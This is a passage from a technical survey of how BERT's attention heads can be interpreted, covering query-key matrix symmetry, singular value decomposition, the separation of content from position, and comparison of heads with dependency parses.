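each score 0, because their symmetric and skew-symmetric parts are equally large. One makes *a* attend to *b* and the other makes *b* attend to *a*. Their sum is fully symmetric and scores 1 (without the extra 2). In the same way, a head that links verbs to their objects and another that links objects to their verbs could together make a layer of BERT look symmetric.

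The formula can also be applied to a single head. O'Desky computed an equivalent figure, the symmetric part's share of the squared norm, for each head in the 14 decoders. Random weights would give a share just over one half. In each model, between 76% and 99% of the heads exceeded that level, and some were almost entirely symmetric. The tendency towards symmetry in single heads is therefore not unique to encoders.

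### Encoders and decoders compared

Saponati and colleagues scored several dozen trained models. A selection shows both the main pattern and an exception.

| Model | Type | Position encoding | Median score over layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Encoder | Learned vectors | 0.51 |
| RoBERTa-base | Encoder | Learned vectors | 0.49 |
| ModernBERT-base | Encoder | Rotary | 0.18 |
| GPT-2 | Decoder | Learned vectors | 0.15 |
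| Llama 3 8B | Decoder | Rotary | 0.00 |
| Mistral 7B | Decoder | Rotary | 0.00 |

BERT and RoBERTa score far above GPT-2, which also uses learned position vectors. ModernBERT was also trained to predict masked words, but its median score is close to GPT-2's. Rotary encoding may be part of the reason, because it makes the matrix that compares two tokens depend on the distance between them. The plain product $W_Q W_K^T$ applies only at distance zero, when a token is compared with itself, so its score may be a poor measure of how ModernBERT compares different tokens.

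Saponati and colleagues got cleaner evidence by training 12-layer models with a single architecture from scratch, some to restore masked words and others to predict the next token. Symmetry scores started near zero, and on all three datasets the query-key matrices of the models trained on masked words became more symmetric, especially in later layers. The training task seems to affect symmetry, even if the proposed explanation is incomplete.

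The theory also predicts that decoders develop a few unusually large columns in M, which would give some components of the attended token's hidden state an outsized influence on the attention scores. On a scale from −1 (only columns stand out) to 1 (only rows do), GPT-2 is at −0.58, BERT-base at −0.08 and ModernBERT at −0.04, so ModernBERT does resemble BERT on this measure. But the published table lists Llama 3 8B twice, at −0.65 and at 0.01, so the table's figures are hard to rely on.

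### Training from a symmetric start

If symmetry suits encoders, starting with a symmetric query-key matrix might save training time. Saponati and colleagues tested this by setting $W_K$ equal to $W_Q$ before training. On Wikipedia text, this lowered the final loss of a 4-layer encoder from 0.984 to 0.812, and the encoder matched the final loss of the model with ordinary initialization in 73% fewer epochs. With 12 layers, the loss fell only from 0.256 to 0.247, and the saving was 20%. On Jigsaw, a smaller set of online comments, the 12-layer model's final loss was slightly worse, at 1.430 against 1.419. In a web summary under the same title, Saponati (2025) adds a 24-layer model whose loss on web text fell from 0.209 to 0.189, but gives the saving as 34% in one place and 44% in another.

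Setting $W_K$ equal to $W_Q$ makes M symmetric, but it also makes every token's key the same as its query, apart from the biases, so each head starts out favoring tokens that resemble the one attending. Setting $W_K$ to minus $W_Q$ would also make M symmetric but would reverse that preference. Without a comparison between the two, the gain could come from symmetry or from the early preference for similar tokens. Saponati and colleagues cite earlier work by Trockman and Kolter, who improved image classifiers by starting their query-key matrices near the identity, and that result has the same ambiguity.

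Query-key matrices that were initialized as symmetric lost some of their symmetry during training, though they stayed more symmetric than randomly initialized ones. Encoders evidently use a skew-symmetric part even when they start without one.

### Pairs of directions

The symmetry score reduces M to one number. Singular value decomposition keeps all of M but rewrites it as a sum of at most 64 simple matrices:

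$$M = \sum_r \sigma_r\, u_r^T v_r$$

Each $u_r$ and $v_r$ is a direction of length 1 in the 768-dimensional space of hidden states. The directions $u_r$ are at right angles to one another, and so are the $v_r$. The singular values $\sigma_r$ are positive and give the strength of each pair. The score becomes

$$x_i M x_j^T = \sum_r \sigma_r\,(x_i \cdot u_r)(x_j \cdot v_r)$$

Each pair raises the head's attention score from tokens with a large positive component along $u_r$ to tokens with a large positive component along $v_r$. A head that linked verbs to their objects might have a pair in which $u_r$ marks verbs and $v_r$ marks nouns. Reversing both directions leaves their product unchanged, so each pair also raises the score from tokens with a negative component along $u_r$ to tokens with a negative component along $v_r$.

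In the two-dimensional example, the singular values are 2.30 and 1.30. The larger one pairs the direction (0.96, −0.29) with (0.96, 0.29), and the smaller one pairs (0.29, 0.96) with (−0.29, 0.96). The cosine between the two directions is 0.83 in both pairs, so this head mostly attends to tokens whose vectors are similar to the attending token's, but slightly rotated.

In *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024) applied this decomposition to encoders that treat patches of an image as tokens. They found that many of the pairs had a recognizable meaning, such as one part of an object attending to another, or an object attending to its background. The singular vectors of M do not depend on the head's coordinates, unlike the matching columns of the query and key matrices, which an earlier proposal used as pairs. Pan and colleagues leave out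 the biases, but a complete description of a BERT head needs the query-bias term alongside the 64 pairs.

### What the trace measures

The trace of $u_r^T v_r$ is the dot product of $u_r$ and $v_r$. Adding up the pairs gives

$$\operatorname{Tr}(M) = \sum_r \sigma_r\,(u_r \cdot v_r)$$

In the example, 0.83 times the sum of the singular values is 3, which equals the trace. Because both directions have length 1, each dot product is also a cosine. Pan and colleagues averaged these cosines, weighting each by its singular value. This weighted average equals the trace divided by the sum of the singular values, and it is 0.83 for the example and −1 for minus the identity. Unlike the symmetry score, it distinguishes a head that gives similar tokens higher attention scores from one that gives them lower scores.

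Across 16 vision models, this average was generally high in early layers and lower in deeper ones, though in some models it rose again near the end. Pan and colleagues also measured attention directly, on 2,001 images each showing a group of similar objects and one odd one out. In most models, patches in early layers attended mainly to the same kind of object, while those in deeper layers attended more to other objects and the background. This agreement is encouraging, but it concerns trends across layers and doesn't test whether the measure classifies single heads correctly.

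One of the exceptions, SimMIM, learns by filling in masked parts of an image, much as BERT learns by filling in masked words. Its later layers attended more to similar patches, but this tendency disappeared after further training on image classification. Pan and colleagues suggest that reconstructing missing patches requires consistency between tokens. Words are less interchangeable than neighboring patches, so BERT may behave differently.

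Whether a positive trace means that tokens attend to similar tokens depends on the hidden states. If the hidden states have mean zero and the same variance $c$ in every direction, a token's average score is $c \operatorname{Tr}(M)$ for itself and zero for an unrelated token. With a positive trace, a token's score is then higher on average for itself, and for tokens with nearly the same hidden state, than for unrelated tokens.

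A nonzero mean and the biases each add the same amount to a token's average score with itself and its average score with an unrelated token, so the gap between the two averages stays the same. Unequal variances change the gap, which is $\operatorname{Tr}(MC)$, where C is the covariance matrix of the hidden states. Suppose M has 2 and −1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If the hidden states have a variance of 1 in the first direction and 4 in the second, the gap is 2 − 4 = −2. Tokens then score lower on average with themselves than with unrelated tokens, even though the trace of M is 1, which suggests that the head gives similar tokens higher scores.

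Layer normalization doesn't prevent this, because it rescales each token's vector separately and the vectors can still vary more in some directions than in others. Estimating C from real text solves the problem, but the result then depends on the texts used. Opposite preferences can also cancel out in the trace. A head with 1 and −1 on the diagonal favors tokens that are alike in one respect and different in another, yet its trace is zero. The trace is still quick to compute for every head, which makes it worth testing on retrieval models, where matching heads should be useful.

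### Projecting M onto the vocabulary

To find which words a head would match, which singular vectors and traces don't show directly, one can use BERT's vocabulary vectors. These represent each token's identity before the first layer. If E is the matrix of these vectors, with one row for each of the 30,522 tokens, then $E M E^T$ contains a score for every pair of tokens, about 932 million in all. Saponati and colleagues trace this use of the query-key matrix to *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* by Dar, Geva, Gupta and Berant (2023). The method extends the logit lens, an older technique that translates a model's internal vectors into words by comparing them with its vocabulary.

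In an informal demonstration on BERT-base, McCormick's *Inspecting Head Behavior through Pattern Projections* multiplies the vector for a word such as "dog" by a head's M and lists the 15 vocabulary tokens whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity with the result. For one first-layer head, the list for "dog" included "hot", "watch" and "guard". The same head gave "disk" for "drive" and "wrist" for "watch", so it may match a word with the other half of a compound. A third-layer head returned "couch" and "sofa" for "couch", as a matching head would. In a second-layer head, the best match for "couch" was [CLS], with a cosine of 0.55.

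Many of the other lists make no obvious sense. The head that paired "dog" with "guard" gave "em", "truck" and "ar" for "couch". McCormick picked out the interesting examples after skimming results for four words in 48 heads, so they could easily be coincidences. The cosines are also often low. Several heads had top matches with cosines of about 0.15, which is what the best of 30,522 vocabulary vectors would reach by chance if they pointed in random directions.

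The projection also omits the query bias, and the cosine ignores the lengths of the vocabulary vectors. Even in the first layer, a head never receives a bare vocabulary vector, because BERT adds position and segment vectors and normalizes the sum.

This mismatch grows with depth, as hidden states mix information from many tokens. The projection still applies a deep layer's M to vocabulary vectors, so the scores describe how the head would treat inputs it never receives. McCormick kept to the first four layers of BERT and said only that the approach seems to work for "at least the first few layers".

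Hidden states can move far as they pass through a model's layers. In GPT-2, a decoder, McCormick compared the hidden state of the final "the" in "The cat sat on the" with the vocabulary after each layer. The closest word was "same" for the first seven layers, and after the last layer it was "floor", the model's prediction for the next word. McCormick then multiplied recorded hidden states by M, which corrects the mismatch for the attending token but not for the tokens it might attend to. For a sentence about a senator, one head's list included "Libertarian". The page's commentary, written by an OpenAI model, describes this as a sign that the head follows political context, but the word's cosine similarity was only about 0.03.

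A better test for deep layers would replace each word's vocabulary vector with its average hidden state at that layer. This requires running many texts through the model, and the average still combines a word's different senses.

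## Separating token content from position in attention scores

A head that attends from "New" to "York" may do so because "York" comes next or because the two words belong together. The attention weight can be the same either way, but on other texts a head that relies on position would attend to whatever word came next, while one that relies on content would attend to "York" wherever it appeared.

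In BERT's first layer, researchers can use the model's weights alone to divide an attention score into parts that depend on words and parts that depend on positions. From the second layer on, each hidden state mixes word and position information, so they estimate the division by taking averages or changing the text.

### The terms of a first-layer score

Write $w_i$ for the vocabulary vector of token $i$ and $p_i$ for its position vector. Leaving out segment vectors, biases and normalization for the moment, the hidden state is $w_i + p_i$, and the score (times 8) has four terms:

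$$w_i M w_j^T + w_i M p_j^T + p_i M w_j^T + p_i M p_j^T$$

The content-content term depends only on the two words. The position-position term depends only on their positions, so it can make every token attend to the next one. The content-position term lets a particular word favor certain positions, and the position-content term lets a particular position favor certain words.

In *Rethinking Positional Encoding in Language Pre-training*, Ke, He and Liu (2020) plotted the four terms for a batch of sentences in a trained BERT. They concluded that words and absolute positions have little to do with each other, because the two mixed terms looked nearly uniform. Such a plot could still miss a strong mixed term for a few words or in a few heads.

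They also trained a model without the mixed terms. It averaged 84.47 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, while an ordinary BERT averaged 82.96. More than half of that gain came from one test, CoLA, which asks whether sentences are grammatical. The model also had separate query and key matrices for positions and special treatment for [CLS], so the gain can't be credited to dropping the mixed terms alone.

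Segment vectors raise the number of terms from four to nine. If the whole input is one segment, every token has the same segment vector $g$. The terms with $g$ on the key side are constant across each row of scores, so they cancel in the softmax. The remaining new terms sum to $g M (w_j + p_j)^T$, which favors the same keys for every query. With two segments, the segment-segment term can also make a head favor keys in the query's segment or in the other one.

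Layer normalization complicates the split further. BERT subtracts the mean of the summed vector's components, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma_i$, multiplies each component by a learned gain and adds a learned vector $\beta$. The subtraction and the gain can be applied to each part separately, so they preserve the split. But the division multiplies each of the terms above by $1/(\sigma_i \sigma_j)$, and $\sigma_j$ depends on the word, position and segment together. Changing a word therefore slightly rescales the position-position term too.

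### A preference that no query influences

In the bias expansion of Bonino and colleagues, the only bias term that affects attention is $b_Q W_K^T x_j^T$, a preference for certain keys that every query shares. The vector $\beta$ behaves in the same way. Its effect on the keys cancels, and its effect on the queries adds to the query bias, so the full shared preference is

$$(b_Q + \beta W_Q)\, W_K^T x_j^T$$

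Because BERT normalizes each layer's output before passing it on, this formula applies in every layer, with that layer's own $\beta$. In the first layer, the preference divides again into a part for the attended token, which could favor commas, for example, and a part for its position, which could favor the start of the text.

*Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) splits first-layer attention scores in another language model into six terms. The additional terms each depend on only one token, and the paper compares the term for the token's identity with how often the token occurs in text. The split explained why, in one head, tokens in real text attended mainly to themselves even though the position terms suggested a different pattern. The head's scores for identical tokens ranged from −50 to 100, while its position scores stayed between −40 and 0, so the match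 between tokens determined where the head attended.

### When content and position disagree

Take the input "dogs chase dogs" and a head whose hidden states have just two components. The first is 1 for "dogs" and 0 for "chase". The second is 1, 4 and 0 for the three positions. The hidden states are then (1, 1), (0, 4) and (1, 0). Let M have 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so that the mixed terms vanish, and leave out the division by 8. The scores from the first "dogs" are:

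| Attended token | Content-content | Position-position | Score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dogs (first) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.24 |
| chase | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0.67 |
| dogs (last) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.09 |

On an attention map, this head appears to attend to the next token. Content alone would give the three positions weights of 0.47, 0.06 and 0.47, and position alone would give 0.05, 0.94 and 0.02. Swapping the last two words raises the second position's weight from 0.67 to 0.95, because the word there now matches in content as well as position.

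Changing the top-right entry of M from 0 to 0.5 would create a content-position term that adds 0.5, 2 and 0 to the three scores only when the attending token is "dogs".

Suppose instead that the query bias adds 2 to the score of every "dogs". The first "dogs" then gets the most attention, at 0.58, which makes the head look more like a matching head than before, even though the bias adds the same 2 when "chase" is the attending token and "chase" matches neither "dogs". Checking several different attending words can distinguish a match from a preference that all of them share.

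The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so the softmax turns added scores into multiplied factors. In the example without the bias, multiplying the position-only weights by content factors of 7.39, 1 and 7.39 and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives the full weights. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, factored the first-layer heads of GPT-2 Small, a decoder, this way. The position-only weights, which Gibson calls a positional kernel, were commonly concentrated on nearby tokens, spread widely with a slow decline, or almost flat.

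Gibson had to approximate the effect of normalization to separate token content from position. In the six heads studied, the approximation typically moved about 5% of a token's attention to the wrong positions. The method would suit BERT's first layer but would need segment vectors and kernels that extend to later tokens as well as earlier ones.

### Averaging hidden states in deeper layers

After the first layer there are no separate word and position vectors to expand. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, replace them with averages. They run many texts through a model and average the hidden states at each position. Subtracting the overall mean from that average leaves the typical effect of standing at that position. Whatever remains of a hidden state after both subtractions counts as content:

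$$x_i = \mu + \text{pos}_i + \text{content}_i$$

This gives the same four terms as before, plus some that involve $\mu$. $\mu$ cancels on the key side and acts like another query bias on the query side. Song and Zhong generally leave $\mu$ out of their plots, but they restore it when testing GPT-2's positional terms because it helps explain why tokens attend nearby.

In BERT, the positional averages lay close to a space of about 12 dimensions out of 768. Their average cosine with the averages for whole texts was about 0.05, compared with about 0.1 for random directions. Song and Zhong also compared the strongest direction of positional variation with the strongest direction of all variation. On web text, the ratio of the first to the second rose from 0.47 at the input to 0.98 after the fifth layer, then fell to 0.60 after the last. Position therefore remains prominent in BERT's later layers,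 although the ratio compares only one direction from each set and doesn't measure position's share of the total variation.

M can link a positional direction to a content direction, so the mixed terms can be large even when the averages are nearly perpendicular. The terms therefore have to be computed for each head. Song and Zhong computed them for selected heads in two decoders, GPT-2 and BLOOM. The position-position term accounted for attention to neighboring tokens, and the content-content term accounted for attention to identical tokens.

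The calculation also applies to BERT, but position 0 always holds [CLS], so the average for that position is also the average for that token. Song and Zhong removed the first token from their measurements, but anyone studying attention to [CLS] can't do that and would have to treat it separately.

"Content" can mean the word, its grammatical role or the topic of the text. Averaging attention by token isolates the effect of the word. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, average how much attention each vocabulary token gives every other, then measure how far a head's output departs from what those averages predict. Heads with large departures included positional heads, as expected, because averaging over all the places where two words occur together discards the distance between them. Their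 models were all decoders (GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen-3). In an encoder, the averages would have to cover tokens on both sides of the attending token.

### Averaging attention weights

A simpler test skips the hidden states. If a head depends only on position, its attention weights should hardly change from one text to the next. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, measured this in GPT-2 with a score they call attention variability:

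$$\frac{\sum |a_{ij} - \bar a_{ij}|}{2 \sum a_{ij}}$$

The sums run over all texts and pairs of positions, and $\bar a_{ij}$ is the average weight from position $i$ to position $j$. A head with the same weights on every text scores 0. A head that puts all its weight on one position, which is equally likely to be any of ten, scores 0.9. *Improving word mover's distance by leveraging self-attention matrix* (Yamagiwa, Yokoi and Shimodaira, 2022) adapted the measure to BERT, where the sums must include later tokens.

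Special tokens can distort the variability score. A head that always attends to [CLS] scores 0 because [CLS] never moves, even if the head selects it by content rather than position. A head that always attends to the final [SEP] scores high on texts of varying length. Reporting variability with and without the special tokens would avoid both errors.

In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) replaced each head's attention weights with its average weights for each pair of positions, so that the pattern no longer varied with the text. They tested this in BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, training a small classifier on top of each altered model for six tasks. Fixing every head lowered performance by an average of 8%, while fixing half the heads had little effect in almost all cases.

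The drop in performance depended on the task. For RoBERTa-base, the score for recognizing names was 0.92 with normal attention, 0.89 with fixed attention and 0.57 with all attention weights set to zero. On CoLA, which tests grammar judgments, the scores were 0.47, 0.31 and 0.09. Fixed patterns seem to be nearly enough for recognizing names, while judging grammar seems to rely more on attention that responds to the words. But the classifier could adapt to each altered model, so these figures may understate how much the original computation changed.

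Hassid and colleagues learned the proportion in which to blend each head's own attention weights with the average ones, and used it to choose which half of the heads to hold constant. Ranking heads by this proportion orders them by how much a task benefits from their response to the text. In RoBERTa-base, about 90% of the average patterns had a visible diagonal, meaning that tokens attended to themselves or their neighbors, and about 40% put most of their weight on special tokens.

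### Shuffling and swapping words

Position vectors are BERT's only source of information about word order. Without them, shuffling a sentence would only reorder the output vectors in the same way. Comparing a head's attention before and after a shuffle therefore tests whether the head uses position. If the attention follows a word to its new place, the head depends on content, and if the attention stays at the same distance, the head is positional.

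In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) shuffled the words of one sentence in each input to classifiers built on BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT. On five of six yes-or-no tasks, between 76% and 89% of the originally correct answers stayed correct. On the sixth, CoLA, accuracy dropped to 51%, about the level of guessing. They also found that 15 of RoBERTa's 144 heads matched similar words in the two halves of an input, regardless of word order.

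The task results don't show which heads use position, because the classifier may not depend on a positional head's output, or a few words may be enough to determine its answer. Shuffling also works best for studying single heads in the first layer. In later layers, shuffling a sentence changes the hidden state of a word like "York" as well as its position, so a change in attention could come from either. Swapping only two words disturbs the rest of the sentence less. Moving a whole text ten positions later changes the absolute positions but keeps the distances between tokens, which helps distinguish a head that attends to the next token from one that attends to position 5.

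*Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (2022) examined models trained on shuffled text. Using 100 sentences from books, it recorded the distance from each token to the one it attended to most, for each head. A model trained on shuffled words still tended to attend to adjacent tokens, even in its first layer, while a model without position vectors had a more uniform pattern. Shuffling after the words had been split into pieces changed the patterns in the early layers. Shuffling whole words keeps each word's pieces side by side, which leaves the model some order to learn from.

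### Regressing scores on several properties at once

These tests mostly change or average one property at a time. A regression can compare several. For a single head, one could fit

$$s_{ij} - \bar s_i = f(j-i) + a\,\text{same}_{ij} + b \log \text{freq}_j + c_{\text{POS}(i),\text{POS}(j)} + \text{error}$$

Subtracting $\bar s_i$, the mean score in token $i$'s row, removes the row's arbitrary constant. The function $f$ has a separate value for each distance. The other terms represent whether the two tokens are identical, how frequent the attended token is, and which parts of speech the two tokens belong to. Special tokens need their own terms. Removing each term in turn and measuring how much worse the model predicts scores on new texts would show what that term adds beyond the others.

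Properties that go together in English are hard to separate. Nouns often follow determiners, so a head that attends from "the" to the next word and one that attends from determiners to nouns have similar scores on ordinary text. Including shuffled sentences in the data removes this correlation, but it also introduces hidden states that BERT rarely produces otherwise. The first layer doesn't need a regression because the exact terms are available.

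### Rotary encoding in ModernBERT

ModernBERT has no position vectors to expand. It turns each of the 32 pairs of components in a query or key through an angle proportional to the token's position. When the head takes the dot product, only the difference between the two angles matters. For tokens at a distance $d = j - i$, the score is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i M_d\, x_j^T}{8}, \qquad M_d = W_Q R_d W_K^T$$

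where $R_d$ is the rotation for that distance. The plain query-key matrix M is the special case $d = 0$.

Suppose a head's queries and keys had only two components, which rotated by 60° per token. If a query and key are both (1, 0) before rotation, their dot product is 1 at distance 0, 0.5 at distance 1, −0.5 at distance 2 and −1 at distance 3. If the key is (0.5, −0.87) instead, a 60° rotation aligns it with the query, so the dot product is 1 for the next token and −0.5 for the previous one. In both cases, the hidden states are the same at every distance and only the rotation changes.

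The pairs turn at very different speeds. The fastest turns 1 radian, or 57°, per token. In ModernBERT's sliding-window layers, 11 of the 32 pairs turn less than 10° over 64 tokens, the farthest a token can attend, so their part of the score depends almost entirely on content. Warner and colleagues set the speeds lower in the layers that attend to the whole input, where the slowest pair turns only about 4° over 8,192 tokens.

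Position now acts by changing how contents compare, so a score has no position-position term. A head can still attend to the next token whatever the words are, if its queries share a common part and its keys do too. Writing $\bar q$ and $\bar k$ for the mean query and key before rotation,

$$q_i R_d k_j^T = \bar q R_d \bar k^T + (q_i - \bar q) R_d \bar k^T + \bar q R_d (k_j - \bar k)^T + (q_i - \bar q) R_d (k_j - \bar k)^T$$

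The first term depends only on distance, so plotting it against $d$ shows the head's overall positional preference. The second term shows how that preference varies with the query. Both terms would cancel in BERT's softmax, but they remain in ModernBERT because the mean key's contribution to a score changes with distance. Shifting all the keys by the same vector, as AttentionViz does, can therefore change ModernBERT's attention weights if it happens before the rotation. ModernBERT's projections have no biases, so the common parts of its queries and keys must come from the hidden states.

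### Contrastive covariance

All the averages so far divide a score into a few broad parts. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, look for the part of a head's queries and keys that handles one chosen feature. They pair each query with a key that matches it on that feature and with another that doesn't, keeping other features equal. Then they average the 64-by-64 matrix of products between query and key components over each group and subtract (the size is that of a BERT head):

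$$\Delta C = E[q^T k \mid \text{match}] - E[q^T k \mid \text{no match}]$$

Singular value decomposition of $\Delta C$ gives the directions in the queries and keys that carry the feature. Its trace equals the average difference in dot product between matching and non-matching pairs.

Lee and colleagues first tested the method on small attention heads trained on artificial data, where they knew the right answer. The method recovered the correct number of dimensions for both hidden features as long as the head had enough dimensions to hold them. When it didn't, the features overlapped and the method failed to separate them. Swapping the recovered parts for both features between two keys at once moved all the attention from one token to the other.

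They then studied Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B. One experiment comes close to separating content from position. Each prompt listed nine objects and their boxes, then ended with a question about where one object was. A head could find the box through the object's name or its place in the list. In Llama, place in the list usually took up two or three dimensions and the name nine or ten. Swapping either part between two keys moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping the same number of random directions had almost no effect. This is stronger evidence than a scatterplot because the experiment changes the keys and measures the effect on attention.

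The number of dimensions is less reliable. Lee and colleagues count the singular values that make up 99% of the squared norm of $\Delta C$. An invertible change of coordinates can alter those values, and therefore the count, but not the trace.

For BERT, one comparison could use identical and different words at the same distance, and another could use the same words at different distances. Keeping everything else equal would be harder than in a decoder. In Llama, changing the question at the end of a prompt doesn't change the keys of earlier tokens, but in BERT it changes every hidden state after the first layer, so the matched and unmatched keys could differ in more than the chosen feature. In ModernBERT, the pairs would also need equal distances whenever the chosen feature is a word.

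### HeadVis and features within a hidden state

*HeadVis*, an interactive tool from Anthropic, expands the attention score further by writing each hidden state as a sum of features, such as "the current token is 1", from a learned dictionary of 10 million. The score becomes a sum over pairs of features, one from the query's side and one from the key's. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) studied heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 and released a demonstration for Gemma 3 1B, both decoders.

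One early head shows that a head can attend to a nearby token because of its content rather than its position. It attends from the second piece of a split word to the first, such as from "ability" to "interpret". It also attends from "776" to "1" in the year 1776, and from one line break to an earlier one. Counting only the distances between tokens would show that the head often attends to the previous token, but would miss that it responds to particular kinds of token. The feature pairs for years didn't fully describe the head's behavior either. When the researchers tried different years in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986.

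Another head attends to places that don't belong with the others. It was tested on 185 sentences that listed five cities as being in one country when one was actually elsewhere. In 98% of them, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other four. But in a text about a trip to Zambia, the same head attended strongly from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a". The feature pairs suggested that this was because the hidden state at "a" carried information about Zambia. An earlier head had copied it there from the name of a Zambian charity. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" cut the attention to "a" from 0.87 to 0.08.

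Averaging by token would miss this, because "a" normally has nothing to do with Zambia. In deep layers of BERT, too, the content a head responds to may have come from another token. To use the same method there, researchers would need a feature dictionary trained on BERT's own hidden states and a separate entry for the query bias. They would also have to look beyond single pairs of tokens. Luger and colleagues note that they studied one query and one key at a time, so they could miss a head that attends to one kind of token only when a better match is absent.

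## Matching attention weights to linguistic and positional patterns

Most studies of BERT's heads start from attention weights rather than scores. They compare the weights with known patterns, such as attending to the next word or from an object to its verb, and label each head with the patterns it fits. This method requires only the model's attention weights on annotated text.

### Scoring a head against a parsed sentence

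A dependency parse links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on, called its parent, and names the relation between the two. In "She watered the tulips", "she" is the subject of "watered" and "tulips" is its direct object, so both have "watered" as their parent. "The" is a determiner whose parent is "tulips". The main verb, "watered", has no parent.

Clark and colleagues used parses like this to test all 144 heads of BERT-base without training anything. Because parses link words and attention links tokens, the researchers first merged the pieces of any split word. Suppose BERT splits "tulips" into "tulip" and "s". The weight from another word to "tulips" is the sum of that word's weights on the two pieces, and the weight from "tulips" to another word is the average of the weights from the two pieces. If "tulip" gives "watered" 0.45 and "s" gives it 0.25, then "tulips" gives it 0.35.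 The weights from each word still sum to 1. About 8% of the words in their data needed merging.

After merging, an invented head might have these weights:

| Attending word | [CLS] | she | watered | the | tulips | [SEP] | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| she | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.75 | watered |
| watered | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.45 | none |
| the | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.60 | tulips |
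| tulips | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.30 | watered |

The next step is to ignore the special tokens and take the other word with the highest weight as each word's predicted parent. For this head, the predictions are "watered" for "she", "tulips" for "the" and "watered" for "tulips", and all three are correct. The prediction for "she" has a weight of only 0.10, but it counts as much as any other.

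The weights can also be read in the opposite direction, by finding which word attends most to "tulips". That word is "the", at 0.15, rather than "watered", at 0.10, so the head gets only two parents right in this direction. Clark and colleagues evaluated both directions for every head.

Researchers also compare an attention head with a baseline that always guesses the word at a fixed distance. In "She watered the tulips", guessing the next word is correct for "she" and "the" but not for "tulips". For direct objects, guessing two words to the left works in this sentence, but in "She watered the red tulips" it would pick "the" instead of "watered".

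### Relations, coreference and the combined probe

Clark and colleagues ran this test on Wall Street Journal articles from the Penn Treebank, a collection of parsed text. The table shows ten of the relations they reported. Head 8-10 is head 10 of layer 8.

| Relation | Example | Best head | Accuracy | Best fixed distance | Least possible accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb particle | gave *up* | 6-7 | 99.1% | 91.4% | 90% |
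| Determiner | *the* market | 8-11 | 94.3% | 51.7% | 88% |
| Direct object | sold the *shares* | 8-10 | 86.8% | 40.0% | 78% |
| Passive auxiliary | *was* sold | 4-10 | 82.5% | 40.5% | 71% |
| Possessive | *its* shares | 7-6 | 80.5% | 47.7% | 63% |
| Object of preposition | in *March* | 9-6 | 76.3% | 34.6% | 64% |
| Adjective | *new* shares | 4-10 | 75.6% | 68.3% | 23% |
| Noun modifier | *stock* market | 4-10 | 70.4% | 70.2% | 1% |
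| Subject | *prices* fell | 8-2 | 58.5% | 45.5% | 24% |
| Clause as complement | said it *grew* | 8-1 | 48.8% | 12.4% | 42% |

The last column is calculated from the two before it. It shows the lowest accuracy the head could have had on the cases the fixed distance misses, assuming the head got all the other cases right. For verb particles, the fixed distance misses few cases, but the head found at least 90% of them. For noun modifiers, the test gives almost no evidence that the head does more than attend to the next word.

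Head 4-10 is the best head for noun modifiers, adjectives, passive auxiliaries and other auxiliaries. These words usually come shortly before their parent, so a single description, such as attending from a modifier to the later word it belongs to, might fit the head better than four separate labels. The head doesn't simply attend to the next token. Clark and colleagues found five heads that gave more than half of their attention to the next token, and none of them is in layer 4. Another four gave more than half to the previous token.

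The 80.5% figure for possessives depends on an adjustment to the scoring. Head 7-6 treats "'s" as the dependent word, while the treebank marks a different one, and Clark and colleagues counted "'s" as correct. This is a reasonable way to describe the head, but it makes the figure less comparable with the others.

Clark and colleagues also tested coreference by checking, for each mention of a previously mentioned person or thing, whether the head attended most to one of the earlier mentions. Head 5-4 did so 65% of the time. Choosing the nearest earlier mention was right 27% of the time, choosing the nearest one with the same main word 52%, and a simple rule-based system 69%. For mentions built on common nouns, head 5-4 reached 58%, compared with 40% for matching the main word. The head therefore seems to do more than match identical words, and Clark and colleagues suggested that it can match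 synonyms.

No single head did well on all relations together. The best one found 34.5% of all parents, while always guessing the next word found 26.3%. To measure what the heads contain jointly, Clark and colleagues trained a small classifier, or probe, on the attention weights of all 144 heads:

$$P(i \text{ is the parent of } j) \propto \exp\left(\sum_k \left(w_k\, a^{(k)}_{ij} + u_k\, a^{(k)}_{ji}\right)\right)$$

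Here $a^{(k)}_{ij}$ is the attention weight from word $i$ to word $j$ in head $k$, and training on parsed sentences sets the numbers $w_k$ and $u_k$. The probe found 61% of parents, and 77% when $w_k$ and $u_k$ could also depend on the two words through GloVe, an older set of word vectors. These percentages are unlabeled attachment scores, which ignore the names of the relations.

A classifier that used GloVe vectors and the distance between words, but no attention, reached 58%. The probe that used attention reached 77%, 19 points higher. The same probe reached 30% on a BERT whose layers had random weights, so the information comes from BERT's training. But the probe learned how to combine the heads from parsed sentences, so its success doesn't show that BERT combines them in the same way.

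### Whole trees from one head

In *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019) asked whether one head could produce a complete parse. Linking each word to the word it attends to most doesn't guarantee one. If "the" and "tulips" attend most to each other, each becomes the other's parent and neither connects to the verb. The researchers therefore also computed the maximum spanning tree, the set of links with the greatest total weight that joins all the words without a loop.

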